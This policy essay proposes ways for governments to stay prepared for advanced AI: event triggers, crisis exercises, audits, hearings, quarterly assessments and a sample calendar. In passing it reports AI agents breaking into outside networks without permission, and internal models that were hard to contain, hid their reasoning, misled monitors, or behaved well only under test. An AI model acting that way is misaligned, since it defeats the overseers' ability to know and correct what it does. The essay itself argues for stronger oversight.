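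Some reports should be due after a specific event rather than on a fixed date. Under the fiscal 2026 defence act, the Pentagon must notify Congress in writing within 30 days of waiving its normal review of an autonomous weapon. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason. A similar rule could apply whenever an agency decides not to test an advanced model, or accepts a company's refusal to allow a test. Officials would then have to explain a decision that might otherwise go unrecorded.

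Exercises simulate a crisis so that preparation gets some of the attention that real crises get. RAND's "Day After AGI" series is the largest set described here. Girven, who works on the series, reports that RAND ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year, for more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, which implies 13 or 14 players at a time. Players have included policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry.

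In the *Infinite Potential* games, players act as a Principals Committee and have to agree on advice for the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which rogue AI agents attack computer systems around the world. RAND ran it four times. Players had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss possible responses and recommend one. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior government officials. In that scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI had helped design, and it causes a pandemic.

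Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction. The sessions are meant to identify the decisions, capabilities and playbooks a government would need. They are useful research for that purpose, and running one scenario several times lets RAND see whether different groups get stuck at the same point. They are weaker evidence of how a real council would behave, because the players know from the start that the crisis is about AI, whereas in July 2026 Hugging Face at first knew only that something was attacking it.

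Canada came closer to a government's own rehearsal in the spring of 2025, when the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, helped run a full-day exercise with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). Participants came from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls its findings preliminary, but recommends that governments immediately assess and address the most challenging scenarios. The Privy Council Office is well placed to follow up because it runs cabinet business, but helping to run an exercise does not oblige it to do so.

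Ministers can evade an exercise by sending a deputy, and planners can write a scenario that the existing plan handles easily. More often, officials take part in good faith but don't fix the faults the exercise reveals, as happened after Crimson Contagion in the United States and Cygnus in Britain. One remedy is to begin each exercise by reading out the faults found in the last one and naming who was supposed to fix each.

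### Triggers, and the British hacking test

A trigger saves officials the time of arguing over whether an event is serious enough for a meeting. Companies already use something like it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model's hacking abilities had reached the level it calls "critical". On September 1, OpenAI said the model had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company also said it would soon release Astra widely, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers.

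OpenAI's threshold did change the company's behaviour. But OpenAI had written the threshold itself and decided what to do once the model crossed it, while preparing to sell shares to the public, so a government needs its own triggers.

A result from Britain's AI Security Institute on December 1, 2026, is a good test of how a safeguard against neglect might work. The institute builds simulated company networks and measures whether AI models can break into them. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, its hardest network so far, in every run they completed. They had no help, and the designers had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest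 in 5 hours and 18 minutes at an estimated computing cost of $50.

Suppose the British government had agreed in the summer that its AI ministers would meet within 72 hours if any model, unaided, took over the institute's hardest network in at least half of its attempts, with a minimum of ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol would not have met that condition, but GPT-6.2 Astra would have met it easily. The 72 hours would have started when the testers confirmed the result, before the public heard about it. Ministers could have decided which hospitals and power companies to warn first and whether to ask OpenAI for further limits.

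Anyone who wanted to avoid the meeting would have had three reasonable objections. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error had given GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A well-written trigger would deal with each of these in advance:

- Tests without safeguards should count, because a thief who stole a model could remove them, and because OpenAI had relaxed some safeguards in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.
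- The absence of defenders should affect what ministers do and not whether they meet, since many small organisations have nobody watching their networks at night.
- A set-up error should lead to a repeat of the test within two weeks, while the meeting goes ahead.

The government did respond without a trigger. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British cyber defence agency, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the agency told organisations in general to reassess their resilience now. A trigger would have put the question of how to respond to ministers, who can give orders and spend money.

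Thresholds become outdated quickly, though. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. A trigger based on that network would have gone off in the spring and been useless by December. The Zero Energy network is now useless as a threshold too, at least for OpenAI's best models. The pace surprised even the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Somebody has to replace the thresholds regularly, and an official who dislikes being summoned could set the new ones too high. The simplest way to avoid a meeting is not to run the test, so the trigger needs a rule that a missing or cancelled test also leads to one.

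### Auditors, legislators and end dates

Independent auditors can find out whether officials did what they were told to do. Congress's auditors exposed a long gap in the meetings of the Pentagon's Responsible AI council, but they looked only because a Senate committee had asked them to. Under a standing order for a yearly audit, they would check without waiting for a request.

Departments commonly evade an audit by agreeing with its recommendations and then taking years to carry them out. They can also satisfy it with paperwork, because it is much easier to check that four meetings took place than to judge whether anyone at them thought seriously. Auditors could instead pick one plan each year and, without warning, ask the people named in it what they would do in the first hour of an emergency.

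Legislative hearings add publicity, which matters if Gilens and colleagues are right that voters would support prevention once they heard about it. Basumallik and colleagues think that sustained interest from even one or a few members of Congress could keep the AGI committee high enough among the Pentagon's priorities to improve its chances. But that interest can end when members lose elections or change committees. Witnesses can also ask for a closed session or avoid the question, as Sean Cairncross did when senators asked about the cuts at CISA. A hearing on a fixed date, with the auditor testifying first, would give legislators something specific to ask about.

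A sunset, or end date, is meant to force a decision about whether to continue a programme. Its supporters have to show what it has achieved, and its managers know this years ahead. The Pentagon's AGI committee, for example, will close at the end of 2027 unless Congress acts. Japan's periodic reviews of its lists of critical technologies are a milder version.

For AGI preparedness, an end date is the riskiest of the nine safeguards, because the work stops unless someone renews it, and a leader who wants it to stop only has to wait. Congress can reduce the risk by setting the expiry for when it has to pass a defence act anyway. But it would make more sense to put short end dates on the parts that go stale and none on the office itself. Trigger thresholds, for example, might expire every six months so that someone has to rewrite them, while the owner and the budget would continue.

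### When a year is too long

Most arrangements governments have used for other dangers run on a yearly or slower cycle. A council that reviewed AI every March would have met in 2026 just before Mythos Preview completed the institute's easier test. By its next meeting, in March 2027, other models would have beaten the hardest test.

Britain's cyber agency is a smaller example. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency launched its annual report on November 3, 2026, with a warning of an unprecedented rise in attacks over the coming months. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had already warned in June that AI would transform hacking and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The institute published its Zero Energy result four weeks after the agency's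 report. The agency had been right about the direction, but its next annual report is not due for almost a year.

Martin also reported that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of software flaws that AI was helping to find. AI's abilities can grow faster than the harm it causes, so a council that met after every new test result would often have little to decide. Short deadlines also produce bad work. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress sometimes gives agencies less time than a task needs. But they also warn that the Pentagon may have too long to assess its major AI systems. Its deadline is January 2028, two years after the law requiring the assessment passed, and companies release new frontier models many times a year.

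A sensible compromise is a quarterly assessment, plus triggers for anything that cannot wait. Each assessment should be only a few pages long, partly because the same staff have to write the next one within weeks.

### Models the government has not seen

A council can review only what it is told about, and the most capable models may never reach the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November 24, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some of these had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

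Mills does not name her sources, and worried employees may be more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter. But the companies did not contradict them on the main point in their replies. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. An Anthropic mathematician also used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is public evidence that internal models are ahead of released ones.

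A trigger that depends on a test before release can miss a model that a company uses for its own research but never releases. Outsiders learned about Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" because the company disclosed it in a report in August. Anthropic was using the model heavily for coding and other internal work and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

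To help governments learn of dangerous AI developments sooner, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends regular interviews with employees at AI companies, a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, and auditors who work inside the companies, modelled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company's new system makes its AI research ten times faster. Some employees see the danger to national security but do not know whom in the government to call or whether anyone would take them seriously.

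In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose adding whistleblower protections and legal powers to collect information. They want governments to build this capacity before they know whether they will need to regulate, because building it takes a long time. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible. That seems optimistic if companies would have to host resident inspectors and trust them with their most valuable secrets. Inspectors who spend years in one company may also start to see things its way, so a government would have to rotate them.

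Access does not guarantee that a council will get accurate information. Some people who spoke to Mills said that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or given monitors a false account of it. A model that recognises a test might also behave well until the test is over. Besides test scores, a council should therefore ask how much of its research a company hands over to a model and how many staff still check the results, because these are harder for the model itself to disguise.

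### An illustrative year

The calendar below is an illustration, not any government's plan. In it, President Trump assigns the goal to the US National Security Council's staff in March 2027, just after the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days run out. A deputy national security adviser with no other duties is responsible for the goal, and the staff's senior director for technology takes over automatically if the post is empty. CAISI writes each quarterly assessment with the intelligence agencies.

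| Month | What happens | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | First quarterly assessment goes to the principals | Approved triggers and a list of models that nobody in government has tested |
| May | Exercise for the deputies: AI agents of unknown origin enter a power company's network | A list of faults, with a name and a date beside each |
| June | Second assessment | Progress on the faults; new trigger thresholds if the old ones are out of date |
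| September | Third assessment | A budget request for the following year |
| October | Exercise for the principals: a rival government appears to have made a breakthrough | Draft orders for the president, ready to sign |
| December | Fourth assessment | A public summary and new thresholds |
| February 2028 | An auditor reports and Congress holds a hearing | A written decision on what to change |

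Three triggers would apply throughout the year. The numbers are judgements, and a real council would have to argue about them.

| Trigger | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | In a government test, a model takes over the hardest available simulated network, unaided, in at least half of ten or more runs | The deputies meet within 72 hours |
| Automated research | Two independent estimates find that AI has at least doubled the pace of research at one company | The principals meet within 14 days |
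| Loss of control | An AI system enters an outside network without permission, or its developer cannot account for it for 24 hours | The deputies meet within 24 hours of the first report |

GPT-6.2 Astra would have set off the hacking trigger. The AI Futures Project's November forecast relied on an estimated 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic. That would have fallen a little short of the research threshold, and it was only one estimate, but the deputies should still have seen it in the next quarterly paper. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly have met the loss-of-control condition, but the first report did not identify whose agents were responsible. The trigger would therefore have to cover suspected cases too, which guarantees some false alarms. If more than two meetings in a quarter proved unnecessary, the owner would have to propose a better threshold.

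Finally, when someone misses a deadline, the council's executive secretary sends the president and every member a notice the next working day, with one line naming the person or office responsible. If the paper is still late after seven days, its subject goes to the top of the next Principals Committee agenda, and CAISI's testers present their raw results without waiting for it. After 30 days, the notice goes to the congressional committees, which can call the head of CAISI to testify.

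The president could order the first two steps by memorandum and cancel them the same way. To make the 30-day notice last, Congress would have to write it into law. It could also add a small financial penalty, such as withholding a tenth of the council staff's travel money until the assessment arrives. If each quarterly discussion took an hour and the October exercise took three, the cabinet secretaries would spend about seven hours on AGI in a year with no triggers.
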